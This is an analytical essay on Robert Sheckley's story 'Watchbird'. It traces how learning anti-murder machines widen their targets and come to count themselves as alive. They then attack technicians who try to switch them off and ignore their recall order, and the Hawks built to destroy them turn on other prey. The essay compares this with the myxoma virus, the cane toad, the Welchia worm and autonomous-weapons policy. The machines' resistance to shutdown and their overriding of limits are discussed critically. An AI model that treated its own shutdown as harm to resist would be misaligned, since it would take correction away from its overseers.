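# The Hawks in Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird": building a learning machine to stop a learning machine

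## What is "Watchbird" about, and how do its machines go wrong?

"Watchbird" is a science fiction short story by Robert Sheckley about flying machines that learn to prevent murder, and about the Hawks, a second kind of learning machine that the authorities send up to destroy the first. It first appeared in the February 1953 issue of the American magazine *Galaxy Science Fiction*, with illustrations by Ed Emshwiller. It came out again in Sheckley's 1960 collection *Notions: Unlimited* and as a small book in 1990. Project Gutenberg, a free online library, released the text in 2009.

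Sheckley (1928–2005), a New Yorker, published his first story in 1952 and wrote short fiction prolifically through the rest of the decade, much of it for *Galaxy*. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Sheckley, Robert*, the wit and sudden plot reversals in these stories usually support a serious point about the disasters of later twentieth-century life.

The story is set in a United States much like that of 1953. Criminologists have found that people about to commit murder give off an unusual brain wave and show unusual glandular activity, and they have built a machine that detects both. The first model was too big to move, and smaller ones in a few police stations did little good because officers could not reach the scene in time. The watchbird is a flying machine that carries the detector and can deliver an electric shock.

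Seven companies make the machines under government contract. At the opening meeting, a government representative announces that the President, with the consent of Congress, wants watchbirds over every city and town. Each company will have a monopoly in one area of the country, on the model of the telephone service. Six of the manufacturers cheer, but the seventh, Gelsen, objects to the learning circuits, which let the machine revise its definitions and methods from experience. The representative reminds him of his own testimony that watchbirds without those circuits could stop only an estimated 70 per cent of murders. Gelsen can answer only that he feels there may be a moral danger in letting a machine make decisions that belong to people. He gives way after the representative replies that no other method stops a murderer before he strikes, and that innocent people would die for a philosophical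 scruple.

Gelsen tries again with his chief engineer, Macintyre, who worked on the original watchbird and has never felt he needed an opinion about it. Macintyre assumes Gelsen fears that machines will become conscious and decide to rule the world, and he replies that a watchbird has no more consciousness or will than a thermometer. He is right, and Sheckley repeats the point when the damage is near its worst. The watchbirds never become conscious and never wish anyone harm. But Macintyre never really answers Gelsen's point that the watchbirds can act on what they learn and that nobody is monitoring them.

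### The five conditions

What Macintyre offers as reassurance is a list of what the engineers have built into the circuits. In paraphrase:

1. The machine's purpose is to stop living organisms from committing murder.
2. Murder is an act of violence in which one living organism breaks, mangles, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of another.
3. Certain chemical and electrical changes give most murderers away.
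4. Some living organisms commit murder without showing those changes.
5. Data that bear on the second condition can reveal these others.

Macintyre calls this foolproof, and Gelsen supposes that it is.

The list doesn't mention human beings, intent, the law or self-defence, and it leaves "living organism" undefined, so its definition is very wide. This would hardly matter in a watchbird without learning circuits, because the third condition would limit the machine to acting on a signal that scientists had found by studying human murderers. An angler with a fish on the line presumably gives off no such signal.

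The last two conditions remove the detector's limits. They send the watchbird looking for murderers who give no signal, and it can identify them only by the second condition, a loose sentence about violence and living organisms. So the change meant to raise the success rate from 70 per cent towards 100 also makes the machine depend on that sentence to decide what counts as murder.

Each watchbird immediately sends whatever it learns to all the others. Thousands of them share facts, methods and definitions this way, with no central control. Each flies on its own and returns to the factory once a week for a check. The reviewer at SFF Remembrance, a site about old magazine science fiction, says this network spreads a single error to every machine, so when one watchbird widens its definition of murder, they all do. The engineers don't notice that this also leaves no watchbird with the older definition,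 so nobody has a sound machine to compare with a faulty one.

### From a hired killer to a surgeon

The watchbirds do prevent murders at first. In one case, which illustrates the third condition, a frightened thief is about to shoot a grocer when a watchbird detects his glandular activity and brain wave and knocks him down with a bolt of electricity.

The story then turns to Roger Greco, a hired killer who feels nothing in particular about the man he is waiting for and so gives off no signal. The watchbird works out from data on the network that he means to kill. It strikes him each time he tries to aim, and the last blow kills him. The fourth and fifth conditions, which the engineers added for killers like him, allow this. Violent crime falls by half and then falls again, and Gelsen is ready to admit that he was wrong.

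The first sign of trouble comes when a watchbird knocks a slaughterhouse worker unconscious, because a steer counts as a "living organism". Gelsen sees this at once and is not much troubled; he tells the meat packers to mechanise their slaughtering. The advice is cleverer than he seems to realise, because the second condition covers only violence *by* a living organism. A machine that kills cattle falls outside it, as long as the watchbirds do not count machines as alive.

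Next a watchbird enters a prison where guards have strapped a condemned man into the electric chair. It fells the warden as he reaches for the switch, then the guard who tries after him. Another guard shouts that this isn't murder. He is legally correct, but the second condition covers stopping an organism's functions and makes no exception for a court order. Watchbirds also strike down a farmer for whipping his horse, which counts as "maltreating", and stop a deer hunter before he can shoot. Hundreds of fishermen, one with a starving family, telephone Gelsen's office because the watchbirds protect fish as living organisms too.

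Target expansion is a convenient name for this problem, in which a machine comes to act against things its makers never meant it to target. Gelsen and Macintyre disagree about the cause. Macintyre thinks they should have qualified the conditions, and that they only need to tell the watchbirds that some things that look like murder are not. Gelsen doubts that anyone could write the qualifications. He says people would have to know exactly what murder is and why it happens to do it properly, and if they knew that, they would not need watchbirds.

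Jesse Willis, writing for SFFaudio, a site about spoken science fiction, thinks the story is really about what separates a killing from a murder. He finds its technology implausible and beside the point. His reading fits the scenes up to here very well. The butcher, the executioner and the fisherman all do what the second condition describes. People excuse them by applying many unwritten exceptions, but the watchbird has only the condition itself. Macintyre might still have a point about the most common exceptions, since it would have been easy to write "human being" instead of "living organism". That change would have spared the butchers and the fishermen, but it would not have helped the executioner or the surgeon who comes later.

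The watchbird needs no new definition of murder to stop the surgeon, because his first cut is plainly a "breaking" of a living organism. It drives him off and stands guard while his patient dies on the table. It does not treat the death as something to prevent, because the second condition defines murder as an act. Sheckley says explicitly that the watchbirds respond to what people do and ignore deaths from what people fail to do. They later ignore starvation for the same reason.

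### Why nobody can switch them off

The government tries to stop the machines before the surgeon picks up his scalpel. While the fishermen are still complaining, the government telephones Gelsen from Washington and orders a temporary shutdown. Macintyre immediately sees that this will be difficult, because there is no central switch. The companies must wait for each watchbird to come in for its weekly check and turn it off by hand. One manufacturer, Monroe, has turned off about a quarter of his this way. Macintyre also believes he can devise a restricting circuit to limit what a watchbird may act against, but he would still need the watchbirds in the workshop to fit it.

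The watchbirds stop coming. In the repair room, Gelsen finds the senior control engineer on the floor, just regaining consciousness after trying to turn one off. Gelsen protests that the machines have no sense of self-preservation. Nobody gave them one, but he then works out how they acquired it. The watchbirds had not yet settled the limits of "living organism". They carried on most of the functions of living things, and no one had told them they were not alive. When Monroe's machines went dead, the others learned of it over the network. If a watchbird is a living organism, then a man who turns it off is "otherwise stopping the functions" of one, which makes him a murderer under the second condition.

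A watchbird has a standing order to return to the factory, but the order to preserve life is stronger and now covers the watchbird's own life. The piecemeal shutdown was therefore worse than none, because it taught the surviving machines about shutdowns and left them free to act on what they learned. A switch that stopped all the watchbirds at once would have left none to learn from the shutdown.

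Once the watchbirds count themselves as alive, their definition of a living thing has few limits. When a sleepy driver named Jackson pulls over and reaches for the ignition key, a watchbird knocks him back against the side of the car. It treats switching off the car as killing, because the car, like a watchbird, is metal and runs. Turning off a radio also counts as killing, since its sound stops and its tubes go cold. Farmers may not harvest grain, because grain is alive. Eventually they may not plough either, because the watchbirds have concluded that the Earth is a living organism and that ploughing breaks it.

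A short blog note, the University of Sydney's *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley* (2026), attributes the catastrophe to the capacity to learn combined with absolute literal-mindedness, and reads the story as a caution about AI. Learning is a cause throughout. Literal-mindedness explains the cases of the butcher and the surgeon, whose acts do fall under the words as written, but not the case of Jackson's car, because no literal reading of "living organism" includes a car. The watchbirds extend the term by analogy, from animals to themselves and then to other machines, using each conclusion as a premise for the next. A tighter wording might have prevented the early errors, but the later ones happen because the watchbirds can redefine their own terms and nobody checks the result.

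By this point in the story, a watchbird that electrocutes a rabbit for eating vegetables counts as one living organism stopping the functions of another, so the other watchbirds should intervene. They never do, and Sheckley doesn't explain why. The closest he comes is a provision in the original directives for killing a murderer when all other means have failed.

That provision does a good deal of harm of its own. The watchbirds find that murder has risen enormously since they began work, because every widening of the definition adds new acts to their count. They take the rise as proof that milder methods do not work, and start shocking to kill. Even before this, an old man with a weak heart had died of a mild shock, given because he was stalking a fly with a rolled newspaper. Now the watchbirds kill wolves for attacking rabbits, and a butterfly for what they judge to be an attack on a rose.

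Ordinary murder also returns. The police homicide squad, which the watchbirds had reduced to a skeleton crew, grows to half again its former size because the machines are too busy guarding cars and punishing spiders to stop people from killing each other. The few thousand watchbirds cannot be everywhere, but they are fast enough that most people stop doing anything that might attract one. No one had told the watchbirds, Sheckley writes, that "all life depends on carefully balanced murders," so fishing boats stay in port, and cattle starve in the Chicago stockyards because farmers cannot cut hay.

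The watchbirds will eventually wear out without repairs. Macintyre estimates this will take six months, or more likely a year, and Gelsen asks him what the country is supposed to eat in the meantime. The government has the same seven companies build the Hawks, armoured machines that also have learning circuits, to hunt the watchbirds. In the story's last lines, a Hawk closing on a watchbird has just discovered that there are other kinds of living organism, and that it must kill those too.

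## Why were the Hawks built, and why do they turn on other targets?

Gelsen himself starts the Hawk project. When Macintyre mentions in passing that a germ has killed off most of Australia's rabbits, Gelsen tells him to work on the idea and to telephone the other companies' engineers. By the time the seven manufacturers meet the government representative again, the engineers have a plan, and Gelsen is the only person there who opposes it.

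### The emergency meeting

The president of Monroe says that the watchbirds were a government project, so the government must take the blame and pay the bill. The representative dismisses this, praises the engineers and authorises their plan. Gelsen objects. He believes the plan will work, but he fears that "the cure will be worse than the disease." Monroe's president answers that people are dying, crops are being ruined and some parts of the country already have famine.

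The representative asks Gelsen what he would do instead, and Gelsen proposes letting the watchbirds run down. He wants the country to admit its mistake and start again, using machines but not as "judges and teachers and fathers". The other manufacturers nearly riot. The representative calls him overwrought, says the President has ordered the plan, and warns that refusing to carry it out will be treason. Gelsen promises to cooperate. The assembly lines must be running within the week.

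Gelsen's proposal to wait for the watchbirds to wear out would have killed a great many people, even though the ending makes him look wise. Macintyre estimates that the wait would last six months to a year, and farming and surgery would be unsafe for as long as the watchbirds flew. Some relief would probably have come early, because the machines wear out gradually. The watchbird that meets the first Hawk is already flying erratically, with many of its parts out of line. Sheckley gives no death toll and no figure for stored food, so we can't tell how many would have starved. Still, losing a harvest and then a planting would have been a catastrophe, and the manufacturers were right to want something faster.

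They mistakenly treat the plan as finished, and Gelsen's speech does little to correct them. He argues that mechanisation cannot cure human problems, which is an objection to any machine and gives the engineers nothing to fix. It would have been more useful to ask what the Hawks would do once the watchbirds were gone, but he asks this only after the Hawks are in the air. As he leaves the meeting, he admits to himself that he explained himself badly and wonders whether he knew what he meant. The threat of a treason charge ends the discussion before anyone suggests building Hawks with limits, which might have saved the harvest without the risk Gelsen feared.

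### What the engineers build

The engineers reuse most of their watchbird design for the Hawks, but make them stronger and faster, with better armour and heavy insulation against electric shocks.

| | Watchbird | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To stop living organisms from committing murder | To destroy watchbirds |
| Learning | Revises its definitions and methods, and shares each change with all the others | Has special learning circuits for hunting; learns faster and more flexibly |
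| Who controls it | Nobody, once it is flying | Nobody, once it is flying |
| Limits on targets | A wide definition of murder, which it can widen further | None: the engineers leave out the restricting circuit |
| What would make it stop | A technician at the weekly check, until the watchbirds stop coming; after that, wear | Sheckley mentions nothing |

The makers rejected remote control as too slow. A watchbird has electronically fast reflexes, and a person on the ground with a radio set could hardly win a fight against one. Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), published seven years after the story, describes the general problem. When a machine acts on its data faster than people can follow, they may not know until too late when to turn it off. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine they cannot efficiently interfere with had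 better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

The Hawks' makers took no such care. Gelsen says that the idea was to get the watchbirds fast, and that this "meant no restricting circuits." Pullman (2020), in *The Three Lessons of the Watchbirds and the Hawks*, takes him to mean that the engineers had no time to put the circuits in. This is the likelier reading, since Macintyre has just remarked on how quickly they rolled the Hawks out, but Gelsen could also mean that a restricted Hawk would have hunted more slowly.

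Leaving out the restricting circuit is much harder to excuse than leaving out remote control. The watchbirds were already flying when Macintyre thought of the circuit, but the Hawks were still on the assembly line, where a technician could have fitted it. The engineers lacked only a design, which Macintyre had been promising since the first shutdown order. When Gelsen raises the matter, Macintyre replies uncertainly that they can "dope something out", almost word for word what he said the first time.

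### Seventy-two, then fifty

The Hawk wins the first fight. A watchbird is diving to save a fly from a spider when a bolt of power passes its wing. The watchbird returns a shock, but the Hawk's insulation absorbs it, and a later bolt smashes through the watchbird's wing. As it falls, it sends the other watchbirds an urgent message about a new menace to living organisms, the deadliest yet. The warning goes out over the same network that had spread a bad definition of murder across the country.

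Macintyre reports that the Hawks brought down 50 watchbirds that day, compared with 72 the day before. The watchbirds are learning to take cover and trying other tricks, and the rest learn something from each one that is brought down. Macintyre is confident that the number will rise again, because the Hawks learn faster.

A short calculation shows what would happen if he were wrong. Suppose that every day's catch is smaller than the last in the same proportion, 50 to 72. The Hawks would then bring down about 35 on the third day, 24 on the fourth and 17 on the fifth, and fewer than three on the tenth. The total, counted from the day of 72, would never exceed a fixed limit:

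72 + 50 + 35 + 24 + … = 72 ÷ (1 − 50/72) ≈ 235.6

Sheckley says only that there are thousands of watchbirds. If there were 5,000, the Hawks would destroy fewer than one in twenty, and nearly all the rest would fly until they wore out. The country would get the long wait that Gelsen proposed, with armed Hawks overhead as well. If the Hawks instead kept destroying 72 a day, all 5,000 would be gone in about ten weeks.

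The drop illustrates why the makers wanted hunters that learn, but two days are too few to show a trend, and a change in the weather or in the number of Hawks could account for it. A hunter with fixed tactics will probably catch less over time, because its prey improves with every loss. But the figures give Macintyre less reason for confidence than he thinks, because the Hawks that caught 50 already had their superior learning circuits.

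### The last lines

Gelsen asks Macintyre what the Hawks will hunt after they get all the watchbirds, and Macintyre has no answer. The story then cuts to a Hawk closing on a watchbird overhead. The Hawk has learned a great deal in a few days of hunting. Its only function is to kill, and "at present" it hunts one type of living organism, made of metal like itself. But it has just discovered that there are other types, which also "had to be murdered."

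The words "at present" matter most here. The manufacturers wanted to get rid of the watchbirds, and killing was a means to that end. But the Hawk's function is killing, and watchbirds are only its current target. Switching to other targets is therefore within its design, not a malfunction.

The phrase "living organism" also leads the Hawks to other targets. It comes from the definition of murder, which the watchbirds had widened to include cars, radios and the Earth. No engineer in the story thinks that a watchbird is alive, yet the Hawk classes its prey as a kind of living organism, so sooner or later it will come across other kinds. If its target were defined as "a machine built to the watchbird design", it would have no other kinds to discover. The phrase is also far more dangerous in a Hawk, which would destroy wheat it decided was alive, than in a watchbird, which would guard the wheat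 and leave people hungry.

Gelsen is wrong about the timing. He imagines the Hawks looking for new prey after they finish off the watchbirds, but this Hawk discovers other targets in the middle of a chase, with thousands of watchbirds presumably still flying. The watchbirds were right to warn that the Hawks were a deadly menace to living organisms, and they are the only machines in the sky that would defend anything a Hawk attacks.

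Sheckley does not explain why the Hawk turns on other targets. He spends most of the story on the watchbirds' errors, so a reader can follow them from the steer to the fish to the parked car, but he covers the Hawk's change in one sentence. He does not say who gave the Hawk the idea of a living organism, or what it saw that changed its targets. Perhaps the engineers, in their hurry, reused the watchbirds' circuits and the definitions that came with them. That is a guess, though it would fit everything in the story.

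John Clute, a critic who has helped write encyclopedias of science fiction, offers a literary reason for the gap. In a 2012 column for the online magazine Strange Horizons, he argues that the heart of a Sheckley story is its ending, and that in the best of them the characters get what they asked for and suffer for it. Such an ending needs to be quick. The Hawk's turn is also weaker evidence about learning machines than the watchbirds' decline, because Sheckley would have wanted a sting in the last line whether or not the machinery justified one.

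One reviewer more or less saw the twist coming, and was reminded of an earlier Sheckley story, *The Leech*, in which a quick solution also leads to a bigger problem. It had appeared in *Galaxy* two months before, under the name Phillips Barbee. In the story, a creature from space turns all matter and energy into growth. The army drops atomic bombs on it, which feed it. A scientist named Micheals sees that the pressure for a quick answer has kept his colleagues from considering anything but force, and he suggests luring the creature away with a spaceship full of radioactive material. This works, but the general in charge has secretly built the ship around a hydrogen bomb, and he sets it off out of personal pride. The explosion breaks the creature into billions of spores, each waiting to be fed.

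The stories do resemble each other, particularly in how urgency narrows the choice of remedies. The endings differ in how well Sheckley prepares them. He has already established that the leech came to Earth as a spore, so the reader could have predicted the result of the explosion. Only Gelsen's question, a moment earlier, prepares the reader for the Hawk's discovery. "The Leech" also has a remedy that works until the general spoils it, whereas the only one anyone offers in "Watchbird" is to wait.

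The blog post *The Law-Giving Machines* (2013) likens the Hawks to "anti-AI AIs", systems that people might build to destroy dangerous AI. It suggests that if such systems came to count humans as AIs, the result could resemble an autoimmune disease. The comparison captures the irony of a defender that harms what it defends, but it fits the mechanism less well. In an autoimmune disease, the immune system treats the body's own tissue as an intruder, whereas Sheckley's Hawk recognises that a rabbit is not a watchbird and intends to kill it anyway.

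### Gelsen's escalation argument

Gelsen's last conversation with Macintyre contains a general argument as well as a warning about the Hawks. He tells the engineer to start designing something to hunt the Hawks, and predicts that this next machine "will have to be even more self-sufficient". Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Each new machine must beat the one before it.
2. To beat it, the new machine needs more independence.
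3. More independence brings more target expansion.
4. So each remedy leaves behind a machine more dangerous than the one it removes.

The first step of the argument is hard to deny, provided that the remedy is always another hunting machine. The weak point is the claim about independence. The hunting figures support it to some extent, since a Hawk must be able to change its tactics if its prey changes tactics every day. But they support only freedom over *how* to hunt, because nothing the watchbirds do requires a Hawk to revise *what* it hunts.

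A fixed definition of the target would also have been far easier to write for a Hawk than for a watchbird. Gelsen doubted that anyone could write proper exceptions into the definition of murder, because nobody knows exactly what murder is. But the seven companies all build watchbirds to an agreed standard design, so they could have specified exactly what a Hawk should attack.

A watchbird that has taken cover may not show the features a Hawk looks for, so the Hawk would have to guess from weaker signs to identify it. The watchbirds' makers had used learning circuits to deal with the same problem in murderers who gave off no signal. A Hawk with a fixed target would instead have to let doubtful cases go. That would be acceptable, because any watchbird that escaped would wear out within a year, and the Hawks only needed to destroy enough of them for farmers to get back into the fields.

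The engineers could have limited the damage from a wrong target by giving each Hawk only enough power for a few days' flying and sending up replacements, since the assembly lines were already running. A recall would have been harder to get right. The watchbirds overrode their standing order to return to the factory once they had learned what happened there. A Hawk has no order to preserve its own life, but a machine whose only function is to kill might also learn that going home interrupts the killing. The recall would have to be separate from the learning circuits, so that nothing the Hawk learned could alter it.

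In the comments on Boing Boing's *Robert Sheckley nailed the problem with drones in 1953* (2013), several readers complain about the missing off switch. One places the story in a tradition going back to *Frankenstein*, in which inventors achieve the impossible but cannot or do not bother to build in a way of stopping it. Another objects to drones with no off switches and to a testing programme that nobody could take seriously. The watchbirds' makers did provide a switch, though only one that a technician could reach by hand. The criticism is therefore slightly unfair to them, but entirely fair to the Hawks' makers, who had just seen that arrangement fail.

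Real militaries have kept some human control even over weapons that must act faster than people can. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, reports that forces typically use weapons that choose their own targets only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. A human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time, including close-in defensive systems, which shoot at incoming missiles faster than any gunner could but still let the operator cancel or suspend an attack.

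The Hawks' makers could have divided the work in the same way. A person is too slow to fight a watchbird but fast enough to notice, over several days, what the Hawks are shooting at. Macintyre has a new figure for the kills every day, so somebody is already counting them. The ICRC wants a treaty to require limits of this kind on types of target, duration, area and numbers, along with human supervision and a means of deactivation or, where necessary, self-destruction. Governments have not yet agreed to one. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported in November that the latest negotiations had ended without a firm commitment.

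The remaining step, from independence to target expansion, is sound if the machine can revise its own targets, as both of Sheckley's machines can and do. The ICRC has a similar worry about weapons that keep learning after activation, because they may apply force in ways their user did not foresee. It thinks such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature, which the law of war forbids. A Hawk that learned only new flying tactics would raise this problem much less. A fixed target, however, protects bystanders only if the machine can reliably tell the target from everything else. A mine, which the ICRC classes as a simple autonomous weapon, has a fixed trigger and learns nothing, but it cannot tell a soldier from a child. A Hawk presumably could identify its target, a silver flying machine of known design.

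Pullman expects people to keep building more capable machines to eliminate the previous ones until the machines have exterminated humanity. He expects the machines to then break down one by one because nobody is left to repair them. He also writes that the Hawks kill most of the watchbirds and then decide that humans are prey. Sheckley states neither outcome, but people are living organisms, and the story's last line doesn't exempt them.

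Pullman's forecast depends on people choosing to build another machine each time. They could instead wait for the current machines to wear out, as Gelsen wanted to do with the watchbirds. But waiting gets worse with each round. Waiting out the watchbirds would have left the country hungry for up to a year because they protected wheat and rabbits. Once the Hawks are flying, waiting means letting them kill whatever they decide is alive.

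## What has happened when one agent was released to destroy another?

Sheckley took the model for the Hawks from recent news. The rabbit germ that Macintyre remembers is the myxoma virus, which Australian scientists had released in 1950, less than three years before the story came out. Macintyre even mentions that it attacked only rabbits, which made it fit to release. The Hawks have no restricting circuits, so they have no comparable limit on what they attack.

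### The myxoma virus

Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported wild rabbits into Australia in 1859 so that he could hunt them. By the late 1940s their descendants had stripped large areas of pasture bare. According to CSIRO's *Myxomatosis to control rabbits* (2011), a history by Australia's national science agency, a Brazilian virologist had suggested in 1919 using the virus that causes myxomatosis against the rabbits. The agency arranged laboratory tests in England in the 1930s, and in 1936 its scientist Lionel Bull began tests in Australia. He tried the virus in the field only after establishing that it did not harm farm stock or native animals.

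In field trials in the dry country where Bull worked, the virus could wipe out the rabbits in one warren but did not spread to the next. He and a colleague concluded in 1944 that it could not control rabbits under most natural conditions, though it might do so for a time where insects were plentiful. The agency tried again in 1950 in the wetter Murray Valley, and by early December the disease seemed to have died out at every site but one. Then farmers began to report sick rabbits. By mid-February 1951 the disease had spread over an area 1,760 by 1,600 kilometres, because heavy rain had produced huge numbers of mosquitoes, which carried it.

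Years of testing had shown the scientists what the virus would kill, but not how far or how fast it would spread. If a less selective virus had spread as unexpectedly, it could have been a disaster.

The original strain killed up to 99.8 per cent of the rabbits it infected, according to the scientific review *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*. The total loss couldn't be measured because nobody knew how many rabbits there had been. Observers drove for days through country once full of rabbits, saw only occasional survivors, and guessed that tens of millions had died. But the first epidemic reached only part of the continent, so Macintyre's "hardly any left" was true of some districts but an exaggeration for Australia as a whole.

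The virus infects only rabbits and hares. *Insights into molecular mechanisms of poxvirus evolution and host range* attributes this partly to a viral protein that disables a defence protein in rabbit cells but does not work on the version found in other mammals. A Hawk has no such physical limit. Its power bolt would kill a cow as easily as it smashes a watchbird, so only the Hawk's selection of targets protects the cow.

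Bull had not tested the virus on people. In 1951 an outbreak of encephalitis, a dangerous inflammation of the brain, struck the same region as the rabbit disease, and many people blamed the rabbit virus. Tourists reportedly passed petrol money to attendants through barely opened car windows, according to the medical journal article *Murray Valley encephalitis as X disease in Australia*. A councillor from the town of Mildura challenged the virologist Macfarlane Burnet to inject himself with the virus. Burnet did so, as did the virologist Frank Fenner and CSIRO's chairman, Ian Clunies Ross. The dose was enough to kill between 100 and 1,000 rabbits, according to *Myxomatosis experiment*, an account by WEHI, the institute that Burnet directed. None of the three fell ill.

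Three healthy men are a small sample, but the dose was far larger than a mosquito could deliver, and the test settled the public's fears. The timing is harder to defend, because the scientists ran the test only after the virus had spread across half a continent and nobody could have withdrawn it.

Despite its narrow target, the virus also killed rabbits that people wanted to keep. In June 1952 a landowner in north-western France inoculated two wild rabbits with it to clear his estate. The virus spread through western Europe, and the next year people deliberately took it to Britain, where the wild rabbit population fell by an estimated 99 per cent. It also seriously damaged farms that bred rabbits for meat and fur, and strenuous efforts to stop it failed. The landowner was thinking of the rabbits on his property, but the virus could infect any European rabbit. The watchbirds' makers made a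 similar mistake when they wrote "living organism" while thinking of people.

In Australia the virus gradually became less deadly to rabbits, for two reasons. First, the virus itself changed. A strain that kills a rabbit within days gives mosquitoes little time to pick it up, so strains that killed more slowly, and spared a few rabbits, spread further. Within a few years, most of the samples scientists collected were of a grade that killed 70 to 95 per cent of laboratory rabbits.

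The second reason was that the rabbits changed, because the survivors were the ones that bred. To measure this separately, researchers took young rabbits from Lake Urana in New South Wales after each yearly epidemic and infected them with one unchanging strain. Over seven epidemics, the share that died fell from 90 to 26 per cent. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* recounts that Fenner had evidence of both changes within two years of the release. The remedy that Macintyre admires was therefore already weakening when *Galaxy* printed the story.

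The virus then changed again. Some samples from the 1990s killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original strain had. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* interprets this as an adaptation to the wild rabbits' growing resistance.

How much of its effectiveness the virus had lost by then is uncertain. CSIRO puts its effective life at 15 to 20 years and the rabbit population in 1995 at about 300 million. The review of the virus gives more favourable estimates, with rabbits in the early 1990s at perhaps 5 per cent of their former level on farmland and 25 per cent in the drier rangelands. Both sets of figures can be right only if Australia had well over a billion rabbits before 1950, which the review says is possible.

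CSIRO responded with a second rabbit virus, a calicivirus. In 1995 it escaped from a quarantined trial on an island, probably carried by insects, about three years before its planned release. CSIRO reports that the virus cut rabbit numbers in arid areas to 10 or 15 per cent of their previous level and had no adverse effects. The agency is judging its own programme, but the sequence still counts against Gelsen's prediction that each remedy must be more dangerous than the last. The second virus also infected only rabbits. Nobody had needed an agent to destroy the first virus, because in Australia it had not harmed any other species.

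### The cane toad

In 1935, people brought the cane toad from Central and South America to the sugar cane fields of north-eastern Australia to control insect pests. *Anthropogenically modified habitats favor bigger and bolder lizards* describes the attempt as unsuccessful. Toads eat almost any small animal they can swallow, so they could live beyond the cane fields, and they now occupy more than 1.2 million square kilometres. According to *Choose your meals carefully*, the worst harm falls on large frog-eating predators, which attack the toads and die of their poison. The yellow-spotted monitor, a large lizard, declined by more than 90 per cent. Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, surveyed 45 sites and found no sign of recovery at most of those where this lizard had collapsed, though a second species of monitor was largely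 unaffected. Bull had tested his virus on native animals before releasing it. A similar test, with a few toads and a few hungry lizards, would probably have revealed the danger in an afternoon.

### Welchia and Blaster

Programmers have released programs to delete other programs since the early 1970s, when Reaper followed an experimental program called Creeper across the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, and removed it. The closest computing case to the Hawks came in August 2003 and involved two worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another.

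The first worm, Blaster, appeared on 11 August. It entered computers through a flaw in Windows, for which Microsoft had published a patch almost four weeks earlier. Blaster reportedly infected more than 120,000 unpatched computers in its first 36 hours, according to Dacey's *Information Security* (2003), testimony to Congress from its audit office. A week later somebody released a second worm, Welchia, also called Nachi. It entered through the same flaw, deleted any copy of Blaster it found, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer so that the patch would take effect.

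The worm then searched the network for more computers, which caused most of the damage. Thousands of machines searching at once produced so much traffic that ordinary work slowed or stopped. CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* reported that Air Canada had to check passengers in by hand, with long lines at Vancouver airport. It also reported that the worm interfered with Kentucky's computers for vehicle registration, food stamps and child support. Air Canada's call centres went down too, but The Irish Times' *Virus cripples Air Canada check-in counters* quoted a spokeswoman as saying that its flight operations systems were unaffected.

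The clearest example is the US Navy's new intranet, planned for nearly 400,000 users, which had come through Blaster without an infection. Then Welchia, the worm meant to remove Blaster, got in, and many users lost e-mail and internet access. Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) reported that the network never fully crashed and was about 95 per cent operational by 22 August. The intranet's staff director called the worm "an unintentional denial-of-service attack" in Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003). The Department of Veterans Affairs also coped well with Blaster but badly with Welchia.

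In September the State Department found Welchia on its unclassified network and cut its connections to embassies for nine hours, which stopped background checks on visa applicants, according to Nextgov's *Worm hits State Dept* (2003). In IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*, a spokeswoman denied early reports that the worm had infected the visa database and said the department had disconnected the database as a precaution. Welchia therefore caused the nine-hour outage only indirectly, through the department's defense against it.

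These reports describe the networks that Welchia harmed, but they do not count the computers it protected by patching them, so they cannot show whether it did more harm than good overall. Welchia did not eliminate Blaster, which was still infecting computers a year later. A director at the security company Symantec told CBS News that Welchia was making it harder for network administrators to clean up after Blaster.

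Ken Dunham, a security specialist at the firm iDefense, said that patching a computer without its administrator's knowledge could cause all sorts of problems, and that Welchia left machines open to other intruders (Naraine, 2003, *Blaster 'Fixer' Worm Sprouts New Versions*).

Unlike the Hawks, Welchia was built to expire. It would remove itself from a computer once 2004 began, and Dunham thought its author might have wanted to give it time to patch most of the vulnerable machines first. On 20 January 2004 a network operator, Van Dussen (2004), told colleagues in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* that traffic was finally back to normal. He estimated that people had cleaned only 20 to 30 per cent of the infected machines, and said the worm had apparently removed itself from the rest after 1 January. This is one operator's estimate, and a few copies survived into February, but the expiry apparently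 cleared more machines than months of manual cleaning. It still came far too late for the Navy and Air Canada, which had their trouble in the first few days.

A second version of Welchia appeared in February 2004. Seltzer (2004), in *Next-Generation Nachi Worm Offers Political Message*, describes how this version removed a different worm, MyDoom, and undid some of its damage. On certain web servers set up for Japanese, it also replaced files with a page listing dates from Japan's wars in the 1930s and 1940s. Within six months, the targets had grown from a rival worm to other people's websites because a programmer had rewritten Welchia, not because it had learned anything.

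### Which failures Sheckley foresaw

A released remedy can fail through target expansion, through sheer volume, or because its target adapts. The cases divide up like this:

| | Target expansion | Sheer volume | Adapting target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myxoma virus | Not in Australia; farmed rabbits in Europe | No | Yes, the main reason it lost force |
| Cane toad | Yes, the main harm | Made the harm more widespread | No; it never controlled the insects |
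| Welchia | Only after a programmer rewrote it | Yes, the main harm | No |
| Hawk | Yes | No | Yes, though Macintyre expects the Hawks to keep ahead |

None of the real agents expanded its targets in the way the Hawk does at the end of Sheckley's story. The toad was already poisonous to lizards when it arrived, and the virus could always have killed a farmer's rabbits. In both cases, testing the agent before release on the animals it might meet could have revealed the problem. Such a test would not have been enough for a Hawk, which might spare every cow during the test and learn a week later to treat cows as targets because they are living organisms.

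Sheckley also foresaw that the target would adapt, and his Hawks catch fewer watchbirds as it does. The rabbit virus gives some support to Macintyre's confidence that the Hawks will keep ahead, since it eventually produced deadlier strains, but that took decades. Sheckley did not consider that a hunter might become milder. The virus did because it copies itself, and the strains that made the most copies were not the ones that killed the most rabbits. Hawks are built in factories and don't reproduce, so they would not become milder in this way.

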